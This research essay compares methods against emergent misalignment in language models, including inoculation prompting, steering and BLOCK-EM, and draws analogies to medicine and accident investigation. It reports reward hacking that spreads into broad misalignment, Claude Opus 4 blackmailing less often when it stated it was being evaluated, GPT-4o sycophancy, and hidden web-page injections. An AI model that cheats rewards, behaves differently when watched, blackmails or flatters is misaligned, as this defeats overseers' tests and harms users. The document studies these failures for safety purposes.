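One proposed way to choose an instruction is to measure how strongly each candidate brings out the bad behavior before training. In four cases, this measure predicted how well the instruction would work, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was a base model that did not follow instructions. None of the candidates made it cheat, yet inoculation still helped. This is some evidence against the simple idea that the instruction works because the model already obeys it.

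The effect of an instruction's wording can be hard to foresee. For data that taught a model to agree with users' math, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

Enkhbayar got a very different result from a similar-sounding change. He surrounded the vulnerable code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Models trained on it produced vulnerable code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for models trained on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% before training. They also included the warnings in every output. His rates for the different training sets are all multiples of one thirtieth, so each may be based on only about 30 outputs, in which case the gap between 76.7% and 83.3% is just two outputs. The results probably differ because of where the text goes. The model learns to imitate a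 warning inside the reply along with the code, while an instruction in the prompt gives a reason for the reply and is absent later.

In two studies, changing the training prompt also seems to have kept the mediating feature from being strengthened, without anyone having to locate it first. When Drake and Eberstadt presented the insecure code as a requested security exercise, LoRA training hardly moved the model toward the misaligned persona, and misalignment fell from 4.75% to zero. Nadaf found that an inoculating instruction weakened the first training step's push toward broad misalignment, while a scrambled version of the same length had about a tenth of the effect.

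Riché and colleagues note two drawbacks of the method. It needs a prompt that can bring out the unwanted trait, which is a problem when the model refuses or lacks the skill, and it can suppress wanted traits. It can also leave conditional misalignment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which uses an invented word in the training prompts, reports a misalignment score of 0.21 on ordinary prompts and 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine.

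### Cheating in a company's own training

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the problem under more realistic conditions in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward by cheating, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Models that learned to do this in production training environments also became misaligned more broadly. On some tests, up to 70% of that misalignment remained after ordinary safety training. Riché and colleagues report that using inoculation prompting during the reinforcement learning reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%.

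These percentages can't be compared precisely, since the 70% is the worst result from a few tests. But they suggest that it is easier to keep cheating from spreading into other behavior than to undo the spread afterwards.

Inoculation did not correct the reward, though, so a model can still earn points by cheating. The instruction only changes what the model learns from cheating. In reinforcement learning the model also writes its own answers, so an instruction that permits cheating may lead it to try more ways to cheat. Riché and colleagues attribute this drawback to the same study. Closing a loophole in the tests would remove the incentive to exploit it, but somebody has to find the loophole first.

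### Going back to pretraining

A developer can also change the text from which a model first learns its characters. In Tice and colleagues' pretraining experiments, adding documents about well-behaved AI worked better than filtering out most text about AI.

Such changes probably have to come early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) computed trait directions from successive checkpoints of two open models. Directions from very early in pretraining could already steer the finished assistant. A filter applied only in the last weeks of pretraining would leave features that formed earlier in place, though it might still affect how the model uses them.

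It is also hard to know what to filter. Many of the web pages that activated the villainous features that Vetter and colleagues studied were harmless in themselves, so a filter for harmful text would have kept them. A much broader filter might remove material that helps a model recognize manipulation or write a convincing villain for a novelist. Testing each new filter requires another pretraining run.

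Fine-tuning data is easier to change, but a lower misalignment rate may not mean the fault is fixed. Li and colleagues reduced misalignment significantly by converting bad advice into the format of coding tasks, or coding tasks into the format of advice, while keeping the harmful content. Mixing subjects doesn't necessarily reduce misalignment either. When Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four fields, 26.9% of answers were misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% when it all came from one field, though the difference was not statistically reliable.

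### Choosing between them

Two studies compared several of these methods and favored different ones. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that BLOCK-EM balanced safety and task performance better than inoculation prompting and preventative steering did. Riché and colleagues, who did not include BLOCK-EM, tested nine setups across five model families. Of the existing methods, inoculation prompting and preventative steering offered the best trade-offs on average, and concept ablation fine-tuning did somewhat worse. The results varied a lot between setups.

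The studies disagree partly because they define success differently. BLOCK-EM counts a method as good if it preserves bad advice in one field and prevents misalignment everywhere else. Riché and colleagues object to tests of this kind because a method can do well by limiting all generalization, which developers seldom want. In their tests, the data taught a useful trait and a harmful one together, such as answering in French and giving reckless advice about extreme sports, and both could generalize. An inoculation prompt that stopped a model from giving bad financial advice would score worse on a test like BLOCK-EM's, although most companies would welcome that result.

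Riché and colleagues' method borrows from both approaches. They train a small set of extra weights, an *inoculation adapter*, to display the bad trait, attach it to the model during fine-tuning, and then discard it. Like preventative steering, the adapter supplies the trait from outside, but it doesn't depend on a single direction. The method suppressed traits that no prompt could bring out, such as hate speech in a model that refuses to write it, and left fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting did. But the simplest version retained less of the useful trait.

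If developers can identify the bad examples and have good replacements, training on the replacements is the obvious choice, because nothing in the data favors the behavior. The other methods are most useful when the same examples contain both good and bad, or when nobody can check the data well enough to separate them. To block a feature with BLOCK-EM or concept ablation fine-tuning, someone still has to recognize the failure and produce it once before preventing it, because both methods find their features by comparing the original model with one that already misbehaves. The features can be reused for other data, as the bad-finance features were, but only in the same model.

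The comparisons also provide little evidence about how long the protection lasts. In the setup that Riché and colleagues describe in detail, the models made one pass through the data, and BLOCK-EM also looked excellent after one pass. Repeating the comparison over several passes would show whether preventative steering and inoculation stay effective longer than a penalty.

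## What does medicine's distinction between symptom and disease show?

Doctors also choose between blocking a harmful process and removing what set it off, and some of their trials followed patients long enough to see what happened after treatment ended. The results don't show that treating the cause is always better. Drugs that reduce stomach acid heal most ulcers, but the ulcers usually return if the infection that caused them remains. A strict diet, however, prevents most of the damage from one genetic disorder without changing any genes.

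Pain is a symptom of an ulcer, while acid helps produce the ulcer. In a language model, the bad reply corresponds to the pain and a mediating feature corresponds to the acid. Filtering out bad replies treats only the symptom, whereas steering the feature changes the process that produces them.

### Ulcers that come back

A duodenal ulcer forms where acid damages the lining of the upper small intestine. *Is Helicobacter pylori Infection the Primary Cause of Duodenal Ulceration* (2013) reports that 90% to 100% of patients with these ulcers carry the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. Drugs that reduce acid let the ulcer heal, but the bacterium and the inflammation remain, so the lining is still vulnerable when patients stop taking the drugs.

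*Effect of ranitidine and amoxicillin plus metronidazole on the eradication of Helicobacter*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993, tested the bacterium's role. The trial's 104 patients had the infection and recurring ulcers. All took ranitidine, which reduces acid, every night for 6 or 10 weeks. For 12 days, half also took two antibiotics and the other half took identical-looking placebos.

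| Outcome | Ranitidine and antibiotics | Ranitidine and placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Infection gone | 46 of 52 | 1 of 52 |
| Ulcer healed after six weeks | 48 of 52 | 39 of 52 |
| Ulcer back within 12 months | 4 of 50 | 42 of 49 |

Three quarters of the ulcers healed without antibiotics, but nearly all the patients in that group relapsed within a year. At least three of the four patients who relapsed after taking antibiotics still had the infection. The result is easier to interpret because these antibiotics don't act on the stomach lining directly, whereas bismuth, an older treatment, might have worked either by killing the bacteria or by protecting the lining. The trial therefore came close to meeting Woodward's requirement that an intervention affect the outcome only through the suspected cause.

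The relapses in the 1993 trial came after patients had stopped the acid-suppressing drug while still infected, and the trial did not test what happens when patients keep taking it. *Antibiotics for people with peptic ulcers caused by Helicobacter pylori infection*, a Cochrane review of 55 trials, compares eradication therapy with both no treatment and continued drug use. In 27 trials, duodenal ulcers recurred in 12.9% of patients who had eradication therapy and 64.4% of those who had no treatment. In four other trials, they recurred in 11.9% of patients who had eradication therapy and 16.3% of those who kept taking ulcer-healing drugs. With only 319 patients, that second difference could be due to chance. Cochrane rates the evidence for both comparisons as very low in quality, but the results suggest that acid suppression can keep ulcers away for as long as patients continue it.

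Steering a finished model away from a persona feature is like taking ranitidine for an ulcer caused by bacteria, because the benefit ends when the treatment stops. The infection corresponds to the model's weights, since the bacteria are still in the patient. Curing it is therefore like retraining the model or restoring earlier weights. Correcting the training data is more like removing the source of the infection, which protects other people but doesn't cure this patient.

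The two kinds of ulcer treatment also work well together. *Evidence-based clinical practice guidelines for peptic ulcer disease 2026* (Sugimoto, Kamada and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining antibiotics with a strong acid-reducing drug, because the drug makes the antibiotics more likely to eradicate the infection.

### Suppressing a warning sign

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles. Doctors in the 1980s knew that these patients were more likely to die. Their plausible explanation, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (2021) recounts, was that the extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping effectively. Doctors might therefore expect drugs that suppressed the beats to save lives.

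The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026), the trial's patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The researchers first checked whether one of the trial's drugs suppressed a patient's extra beats. They then randomly assigned only the patients who responded to either the drug that had worked or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports the total deaths for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of 10 months.

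| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |

The researchers stopped this part of the trial early. They then tested a third drug, moricizine, in a second trial, which also ended early because more of the treated patients died.

The trial shows that a drop in the number of extra beats was not evidence that a patient would live longer. It doesn't establish whether the extra beats helped cause death or were only a marker of a damaged heart, because the drugs can also cause dangerous arrhythmias, and this harm could have outweighed a real benefit from suppressing the beats. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that arrhythmias and episodes of poor blood supply to the heart were about as common with the drugs as without them, but more often fatal.

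Developers would make a similar mistake if they suppressed a feature because it predicted misbehavior, then judged the edit by how far the feature's activity had fallen. Vetter and colleagues found that many of the features that change most during bad training have little effect when researchers steer with them. Even a feature that does have an effect can be a poor target for a particular edit. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a misaligned persona during training, the finished model gave misaligned answers about twice as often. Doctors have to judge a treatment for heart patients by how many die, and developers likewise have to judge an edit by how many bad replies the model gives.

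A test for the underlying cause can mislead too. Doctors often check for *H. pylori* with a breath test, which can also respond to other bacteria that colonize a stomach with little acid. Sugimoto and colleagues describe "endless eradication", in which patients get further courses of antibiotics although an earlier one worked. A developer could do something similar by retraining a model until its toxic persona feature was back to its original level. In one of Wang and colleagues' models, this feature remained raised after the misbehavior had almost disappeared. (The raised feature might still matter on prompts they hadn't tried, so the reading would be a reason for more tests, though not by itself for more training.)

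### A genetic disorder controlled by diet

Phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder that affects about one in 10,000 newborns in Europe. The liver lacks a working version of the enzyme that converts phenylalanine, an amino acid found in food, into another amino acid. Phenylalanine then builds up in the blood and brain, and without treatment it causes intellectual disability. The main treatment is a diet low in phenylalanine, which doctors start soon after newborn screening. The diet doesn't repair the gene or the enzyme, but *The complete European guidelines on phenylketonuria* (2017) report that patients who start treatment early no longer develop profound disability.

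Phenylalanine seems to cause the damage in PKU, not just mark it. *Treatment goals for adults with early treated PKU* (2026) estimates that an extra 400 micromoles of phenylalanine per liter of a child's blood lowers IQ by half a standard deviation, or about 7.5 points on the usual scale. According to *Adult PKU Clinics in the UK*, doctors before the 1980s stopped the low-phenylalanine diet before patients were 10, although by 1967 researchers had linked stopping it to declining IQ.

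Whether adults need the diet is less certain. Some stop and remain well, but adults who had early treatment do somewhat worse as a group on cognitive tests, and these deficits could have begun at any earlier age. *The effect of improved dietary control on cognitive and psychiatric functioning* (2021) followed nine adults who resumed the diet after an average of 19 years without it. Their cognitive scores improved with time on the diet, but the study was small and had no comparison group, so practice at taking the tests could explain some of the improvement. The diet is also hard to maintain. *Living with phenylketonuria in adulthood* (2018) notes that most patients keep to it in childhood, but fewer do after adolescence.

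The equivalent treatment for a model is a feature edit that stays in place as long as anyone uses the model. A company could apply steering in every run or build an ablation into the weights. If the edit reliably prevented the harm, calling it "merely treating the mechanism" would be as unfair as saying that about the diet.

However, the diet has an advantage over feature edits. The body can't make phenylalanine, an *essential* amino acid, so restricting it in food restricts the whole supply. The return of refusals in Glass and colleagues' edited models suggests that a neural network, by contrast, can produce the same behavior without a particular feature.

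### Causes that work only in combination

Epidemiologists have a model that explains why treating either the gene or its effects could prevent the same disability. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a *sufficient cause* as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease, and call each condition a *component cause*. Because the set is minimal, blocking any one component prevents the cases that depend on it. One set for phenylketonuria contains the genetic defect and a normal diet, so calling the disability purely genetic is misleading.

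A disease can have several sufficient causes, each a combination of conditions. Most people who carry *H. pylori* never get a duodenal ulcer, so the infection must combine with other conditions to cause one, such as a susceptible lining and enough acid. Other combinations don't include the infection. The Japanese *Evidence-based clinical practice guidelines for peptic ulcer disease 2020* list aspirin, anti-inflammatory painkillers and smoking among the reasons ulcers recur after successful eradication. Eradicating the infection prevents only the ulcers that depend on it.

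This model fits language models well if the random draw in sampling counts as another component. Suppose a villainous answer requires an active villain persona feature, a weakened assistant feature and a prompt that allows such an answer. Changing any of the three would prevent it. A sarcastic answer with dangerous advice might come from a different set of components that doesn't include the villain feature. Editing one feature can therefore prevent every bad reply in one group without affecting those in another.

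It also follows that the shares of a problem due to different causes can add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years:

| | Doesn't drink | Drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

Among people who both smoke and drink, smoking accounts for 12 − 3 = 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%. Drinking accounts for 12 − 4 = 8 of the 12, or 67%. The two shares add up to 142% because some cases need both causes. The same kind of overlap could explain how suppressing a persona feature and strengthening an assistant feature can each remove most of the misalignment from the same model.

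Which component looks like *the* cause depends partly on what varies in the data. Rothman and Greenland describe a strain of fowl whose legs turn yellow if the birds eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will see yellow legs in only one and think the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, will blame the diet. The same thing can happen in research on emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein compare 12 open models, which draws attention to differences between models, while Vetter and colleagues compare good and bad training answers, which draws attention to the data. Both studies could be right about the same failure.

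### When old mechanisms give way to new ones

Blocking a mechanism works less well if the underlying cause can start to act through another. *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease* (Link and Phelan, 1995) argues that this is true of poverty. In 1964 the sociologist Charles Kadushin observed that most of the known reasons poorer Americans had worse health, such as bad sanitation and lack of immunization, were disappearing. He concluded that the lower classes were no longer more likely to develop disease. But the gap persisted, and for some outcomes may have widened.

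By the 1990s, researchers were attributing the gap to smoking, exercise and diet instead. Before the 1960s, there was no evidence that poorer people smoked more. As knowledge of smoking's dangers spread, better-off people became less likely to start and more likely to quit. Link and Phelan call social status a *fundamental cause* because it gives people resources, including money, knowledge and social connections, that they can use against whatever risks exist at the time. They concede that controlling individual risks improves public health, but think the gap will last unless the distribution of resources changes.

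It is hard to tell how much of the gap social status causes, because illness can also make people poorer. Link and Phelan cite a study in Israel that concluded that status had the stronger influence on depression in women, while for schizophrenia the evidence pointed more toward illness affecting status.

They also state that new mechanisms can replace blocked ones only because circumstances change, a condition that matters for feature edits. In a static world, with no new diseases, risks, knowledge or treatments, blocking the known mechanisms one by one would steadily weaken the link between poverty and disease.

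A finished model with fixed weights is close to the static case. If researchers found and blocked every route to a behavior on a fixed set of prompts, it would not return on those prompts, though new kinds of prompts can change the model's circumstances. Continued training on bad data is much more like the changing world that Link and Phelan describe, and in BLOCK-EM the misalignment did return by another route. The data then acts as a fundamental cause because it keeps favoring the behavior, whichever feature produces it. The resemblance is limited to this pattern, since people use their money and knowledge deliberately, whereas training adjusts weights to reduce the loss.

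### Case reports for models

*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) adapts the medical case report to AI models. Each report has 13 sections, including the presenting concern, examination findings, alternative diagnoses and possible treatments. Jeong collected 20 cases and grouped them by mechanism rather than symptom. For example, two models may share the symptom of making up facts, but they should be treated differently if one was trained on wrong data and the other has a system prompt that pressures it to answer even when it is unsure.

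Jeong separates a model's *core*, its weights and training, from its *shell* of instructions and surroundings. He calls treating a core problem through the shell alone "palliative at best". One of his own cases fits this claim poorly. An AI agent received 76 ambiguous instructions over 30 days and never asked for clarification. Jeong attributes this to training that rewards apparent competence, which would make it a core problem. But adding a rule about clarification to the agent's instructions reportedly eliminated rework over the next 10 days. If that result held up, the added rule would be closer to the phenylketonuria diet than to a palliative.

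The evidence for that case is weak because the agent itself reported the observations. The same agent supplied 8 of the 20 cases, so several apparent disorders could be aspects of one agent's behavior. Only one case is based on a controlled experiment that changed a single variable. In it, competitive instructions reduced cooperation between two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 from about 95% to 20% in a repeated game. The experiment changed the instructions, not the training, so it can't confirm the diagnoses that attribute disorders to training.

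The format would still be useful to investigators, because it makes them list alternative explanations and state how strong their evidence is. But the core is too broad a category for finding root causes. It includes both the features in a finished model and the training that produced them, and the two need different repairs. A case report that recorded them separately would show whether anyone had tested each one.

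### How a model differs from a patient

Medical trials compare groups because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. The ulcer trial shows that antibiotics prevented most relapses, but not which patients would have stayed well without them. But a developer can copy a model, edit one copy, and send both copies the same prompts with the same random draws. Any difference in their replies is then due to the edit. The developer can therefore catch a harmful edit before release, provided the tests cover whatever the edit damages.

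Developers can also return to an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or retrain the model without the suspected data. Patients with phenylketonuria have no earlier, healthy version to return to, and gene therapy for the disorder is still emerging. A company that has the old weights or the training data therefore has less excuse for relying on permanent control, though someone who has only the finished weights may have no better option.

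An exact comparison between two copies of a model still tests only that model. The ulcer trial included 104 different people, which gives some reason to expect similar results in other patients. A thousand copies of one model lack that variety, and results can differ between models. The strongest persona feature in Gemma 3, for example, had a much larger effect than the strongest one in Qwen. Models also don't always behave the same way in tests as in use. An ulcer is visible through an endoscope whether or not the patient is in a trial, but Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far less often in runs where it stated that it was in an evaluation.

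## What do accident investigators mean by a root cause, and why do some reject the term?

Accident investigators examine the organization that built or ran whatever failed, as well as the failure itself. Many of them call something a root cause if correcting it would prevent a repeat of the accident and others like it. Others avoid the term because they think it encourages people to look for a single culprit when many causes together produced the accident. Studies of hospitals have also found that searches for root causes often lead to little more than retraining staff.

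### Official definitions

The US Department of Energy oversees nuclear sites and laboratories. Its *Causal Analysis* (2024), a standard for investigating incidents there, defines direct, contributing and root causes. The examples below come from *Overview of Occurrence Investigation*, part of the department's 1992 guidance, which applies similar definitions to a leak.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
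|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | The immediate event or condition that caused the incident | A faulty component |
| Contributing cause | Made the incident more likely, together with other causes, but did not cause it alone | Operators had too little training in detecting leaks, so the leak got worse |
| Root cause | Correcting it would prevent the same or similar incidents | Managers did not control maintenance properly, so workers used the wrong seal material |

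Whether something is a root cause doesn't depend on when it occurred. A factory may have made the faulty component years before the leak, while managers may still be neglecting maintenance on the day of the leak. The neglect is the root cause because correcting it would prevent other leaks too.

The 1992 guidance tells investigators to follow the series of causes until they reach "the fundamental, correctable cause". If lightning shuts down a plant, the shutdown would not have happened without the lightning. But lightning is not the root cause under this definition, because nobody can correct the weather. The 2024 standard treats lightning as *what* happened rather than *why*, and suggests checking whether the plant's design accounted for it.

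Aviation uses different definitions. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for investigating air accidents. Its *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020) defines "causes" and "contributing factors" but not "root cause". Causes are the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to an accident, while contributing factors are those whose absence would have made it less likely or less severe. This is less demanding than DOE's definition, since few corrections can guarantee that an accident will never recur. Aviation investigators still look for underlying causes. In ICAO's *Report on Agenda Item 1.4*, a 2008 meeting recommended that final reports list "both the immediate and the deeper systemic causes".

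The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) also sets a standard of proof. Under its *Investigation report terminology*, a factor contributed if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened or would probably have done less harm, where "probably" means a likelihood of at least 66%. A factor also counts if another contributing factor would probably not have existed without it, so investigators can work backward one step at a time.

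Uncertainty grows with each step back from the accident. If investigators are 70% sure of each of three links in a causal chain, and the links are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.7³, or about 34%. Organizational causes are often several steps from the accident, so the evidence for them tends to be weaker than the evidence for a broken part.

### Active failures and latent conditions

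The psychologist James Reason distinguished between *active failures* and *latent failures*, also called latent conditions. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes active failures as errors or rule violations by frontline workers. Latent failures are weaknesses in the organization, such as poor management decisions and flawed designs, and can exist for years without doing visible harm.

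Reason compared an organization's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. If the defenses were independent, four that each fail once in a hundred times would all fail together only once in 100 million. But DOE warns that the holes can move and that defenses can erode one another. A single latent condition can also weaken several defenses at once.

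### The missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

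The direct cause was that the four bolts meant to keep the plug from sliding upward were missing. Without them, the plug had moved up by fractions of an inch on earlier flights, until it cleared the stops that held it in. Investigators found no sign that bolts had pressed against the edges of the bolt holes, so the bolts must have been missing before the plug moved.

A Boeing review found that either one of the two lower bolts, or the two upper bolts together, would have been enough to hold the plug. The plug was therefore protected if a bolt broke, but not if someone forgot to put the bolts back, because opening it meant removing all four.

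In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, needed to open the plug to reach five faulty rivets next to it. Boeing's rules required a *removal record*, which would have listed the steps for putting everything back and called for an inspection afterwards. On September 17, a senior manager noted that workers had to create the record before opening the plug. The next morning, somebody opened it without creating one.

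Somebody closed the plug again on September 19, when nobody from the door team was on duty. Workers then covered the area with insulation. A quality inspector checked only the work listed in the records, which omitted the plug, and signed off on the area.

The people who opened and closed the plug committed the active failures, but the NTSB never learned who they were. None of the employees who gave statements or interviews said they knew. The investigators could still examine the latent conditions:

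- Boeing's instruction on removal records was more than 50 pages long and had more to say about when workers did *not* need a record than about when they did. Boeing had made substantive revisions to it 11 times since 2013.
- Door workers learned on the job, mostly by doing routine tasks. Between 2022 and September 2023, the factory had records of opening or removing these plugs on only six planes, although it was producing at least 30 a month. The one team member with experience of opening them was on leave.
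- Boeing had hired many people without manufacturing experience and had not formally assessed the risks of doing so.
- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees Boeing, knew of problems with the instruction. Yet none of the 68 suspected violations that its inspectors recorded at Renton in the year before the plug was opened referred to it.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, and that ineffective FAA oversight contributed. In the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said the same deficiencies could just as easily have led to other manufacturing defects. This probable cause is therefore close to what DOE would call a root cause.

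The evidence that the bolts were missing is very strong, but the evidence for the organizational cause is less direct. The NTSB could not determine whether the person who opened the plug knew how important the removal record was, because nobody identified that person. Someone who knew the rule and ignored it to save time might have done the same after better training. But workers had failed to create required removal records before, which makes it much more likely that the problem lay in the factory's procedures than in one careless person.

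### Five whys, and where to stop

A popular way to look for root causes is to ask "why?" about five times in a row. For the door plug, the answers might go like this:

1. The plug came off because its bolts were missing.
2. The bolts were missing because whoever closed the plug had no list of steps for securing it.
3. There was no list because whoever opened the plug did not create a removal record.
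4. That person did not create one because the instruction was confusing and the training was poor.
5. The instruction was still confusing because ten years of corrections by Boeing had not worked.

Other questions lead to different causes, although this path appears to lead to the root cause. Asking why someone could close the plug without bolts and leave no visible sign leads to the plug's design. Asking why anyone needed to open it leads to rivets that a supplier had installed badly. Asking why so many workers were inexperienced leads to Boeing's workforce cuts, which came after two fatal crashes of 737 MAX planes in 2018 and 2019, and again during the pandemic. This last path goes back furthest in time, but it ends at events that nobody can now correct.

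Trainers often illustrate the "5 whys" technique with a story about a decaying monument in Washington. The harsh chemicals that cleaners used to remove bird droppings were damaging the stone. The birds came to eat spiders, the spiders came to eat insects, and the insects came because of the evening lights, so the solution was to change the lighting. Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, found that the story is incomplete and gets details wrong. Even if it were accurate, a gentler cleaning method might have protected the stone without anyone learning about the insects.

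Some official guidance now discourages the five whys technique for serious investigations. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) recommends it only for a "very superficial review of a simple problem". DOE accepts it for a quick analysis of the most probable cause, but does not prefer it for finding root causes.

DOE suggests that people who use the technique stop when the next "why?" becomes difficult to answer. That may only mean that they don't know enough to answer it. Stopping at a correctable cause is a better rule, but which causes are correctable depends on who is correcting them. A mechanic can reinstall a bolt, Boeing can rewrite an instruction, and the FAA can change how it plans audits. The NTSB could follow the causes past Boeing because it can also address recommendations to the FAA.

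### Strong and weak remedies

Safety specialists often rank remedies by how little they depend on people's memory and attention. Redesigns that make an error impossible or harmless come first, checklists and software changes come in the middle, and warnings, new rules and retraining come last. The remedies for the door plug vary in this respect and in how many kinds of accident they could prevent.

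| Remedy | How much it depends on people | What it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Extra devices that hold the plug even without bolts, and that workers must engage before they can install the wall panels | Very little | Loose door plugs |
| Cords that leave removed bolts hanging in plain view | Somewhat | Forgotten door-plug bolts |
| A clearer instruction on removal records | A lot | Mistakes after removing any part |
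| Regular training on removal records | A lot | Mistakes after removing any part |

The new devices are the strongest remedy but also the narrowest. They would probably have prevented the accident, but they would do nothing about an undocumented repair elsewhere on the plane. Training covers every part but depends on each worker remembering it. The NTSB recommended all of these remedies, which makes sense because none is both strong and broad.

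Boeing also changed its software in 2024 so that only workers with additional training could start a removal record. This might reduce badly written records, but it would not by itself stop someone from opening a plug without a record. It could make that more tempting if no authorized worker is available.

### The case against "root cause"

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) wants accident reports to drop the word "cause" and prefers "contributing factors". It argues in *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) that journalists often read only the paragraph on causes, and that calling an error a cause implies blame. It says investigators in Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Israel, New Zealand and Uruguay already avoid "causes" in their reports. This objection is more about how people read the reports than about how accidents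 happen, since investigators still have to judge what would have happened without a given factor.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has the deeper objection that accidents can happen without any component breaking. In her account, they happen when a system's controls fail to keep it within safe limits. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. When the lander's legs unfolded, they probably produced a brief signal that the software interpreted as a landing, so it shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software each did what their designers had specified, so a search for a failed component would have missed the fault, which lay in how they interacted.

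Leveson's approach suits the door plug well. Boeing and the FAA had both received reports of trouble with the instruction, but Boeing's corrections did not work, and the FAA's planning system did not ensure that inspectors followed up on earlier findings. Preventing another such accident requires repairing this feedback as well as the instruction.

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argue that investigators partly construct causes instead of simply finding them. Hollnagel's slogan is "what you look for is what you find". *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* likewise notes that the assumptions behind an accident model affect the results of an analysis. A model from the 1930s describes an accident as a row of five falling dominoes, four of which mainly concern the person involved. An investigator using that model would concentrate on the unknown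 mechanic, while one who had read Reason would be more likely to examine the 50-page instruction.

This is a good reason to try more than one accident model, but some choices of cause are still sounder than others. The bolts were missing regardless of which model an investigator preferred, and engineers can test whether a redesigned plug stays shut without them.

### What happened in hospitals

The best evidence against root-cause analysis in practice comes from hospitals. According to *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, the body that accredits most American hospitals has required root-cause analysis after serious incidents since 1995. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of research on local hospital investigations, found that less than 7% of the recommendations from these investigations might count as strong or focused on the system, such as simplifying a process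 or standardizing equipment.

*Our first review*, a study of public hospitals in Hong Kong, also found mostly weak recommendations. In one case, a patient received the wrong dose of an antibiotic, and the investigators listed unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist as a root cause without explaining what had been unclear. Their remedy was to discuss the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

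Some investigators see the same failures recur. One participant in *What are the experiences of team members involved in root cause analysis?* compared the work to "a bit of a revolving wheel". Such comments are weak evidence that the method fails, because a common error can keep happening after an investigation has made it less frequent. The studies of recommendations are similarly limited because they rate how strong the remedies look without measuring whether patients become safer. *Root Cause Analysis*, a primer for health workers, says that few data exist to support the method's effectiveness, so it remains unclear how well it works.

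*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) also objects to the name, because it encourages people to look for a single root cause. The consultancy Patient Safety Solutions replied in *Forget Brexit* (2016), after the article first appeared online. It agreed with most of the criticisms but still called root-cause analysis probably the most important learning tool for an organization with a good safety culture.

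A defender of root cause analysis could say that the Hong Kong investigators stopped too soon and that a proper analysis would have examined how the communication broke down. A critic could reply that if hospitals in many countries keep stopping too soon, the method makes it too easy to do so. Researchers could settle this by assigning some hospitals to a different method and comparing how often the same kinds of incident recur. Renaming the method "systems analysis", as some have suggested, would do little if hospitals continued to respond to incidents with training sessions.

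### Behind the bad reward

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls the analysis of AI incidents "nascent". One of the more developed proposals is *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which covers AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. It sorts the causes of an incident into three types. *System factors* are choices in training, development and design that make incidents more likely. *Contextual factors* come from the agent's surroundings, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. *Cognitive errors* are failures in how the agent handles a task, such as misunderstanding a request.

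In this scheme, a training cause is a system factor, and a mediating feature could help explain a cognitive error. A training cause also resembles one of Reason's latent conditions, because it may do no visible harm until a prompt triggers it. The framework helps ensure that investigators consider all three types, but it only generates hypotheses, which investigators must still test with methods such as steering and retraining.

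The people who made the training choices also had reasons for them, and other people approved the result. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, recommends that investigators study the chain of organizational decisions behind a technical failure as well as the failure itself, as aviation investigators nearly always do.

OpenAI described some of these decisions in its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. It suspected that a combination of reward signals had caused the sycophancy, but it also reported that its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release.

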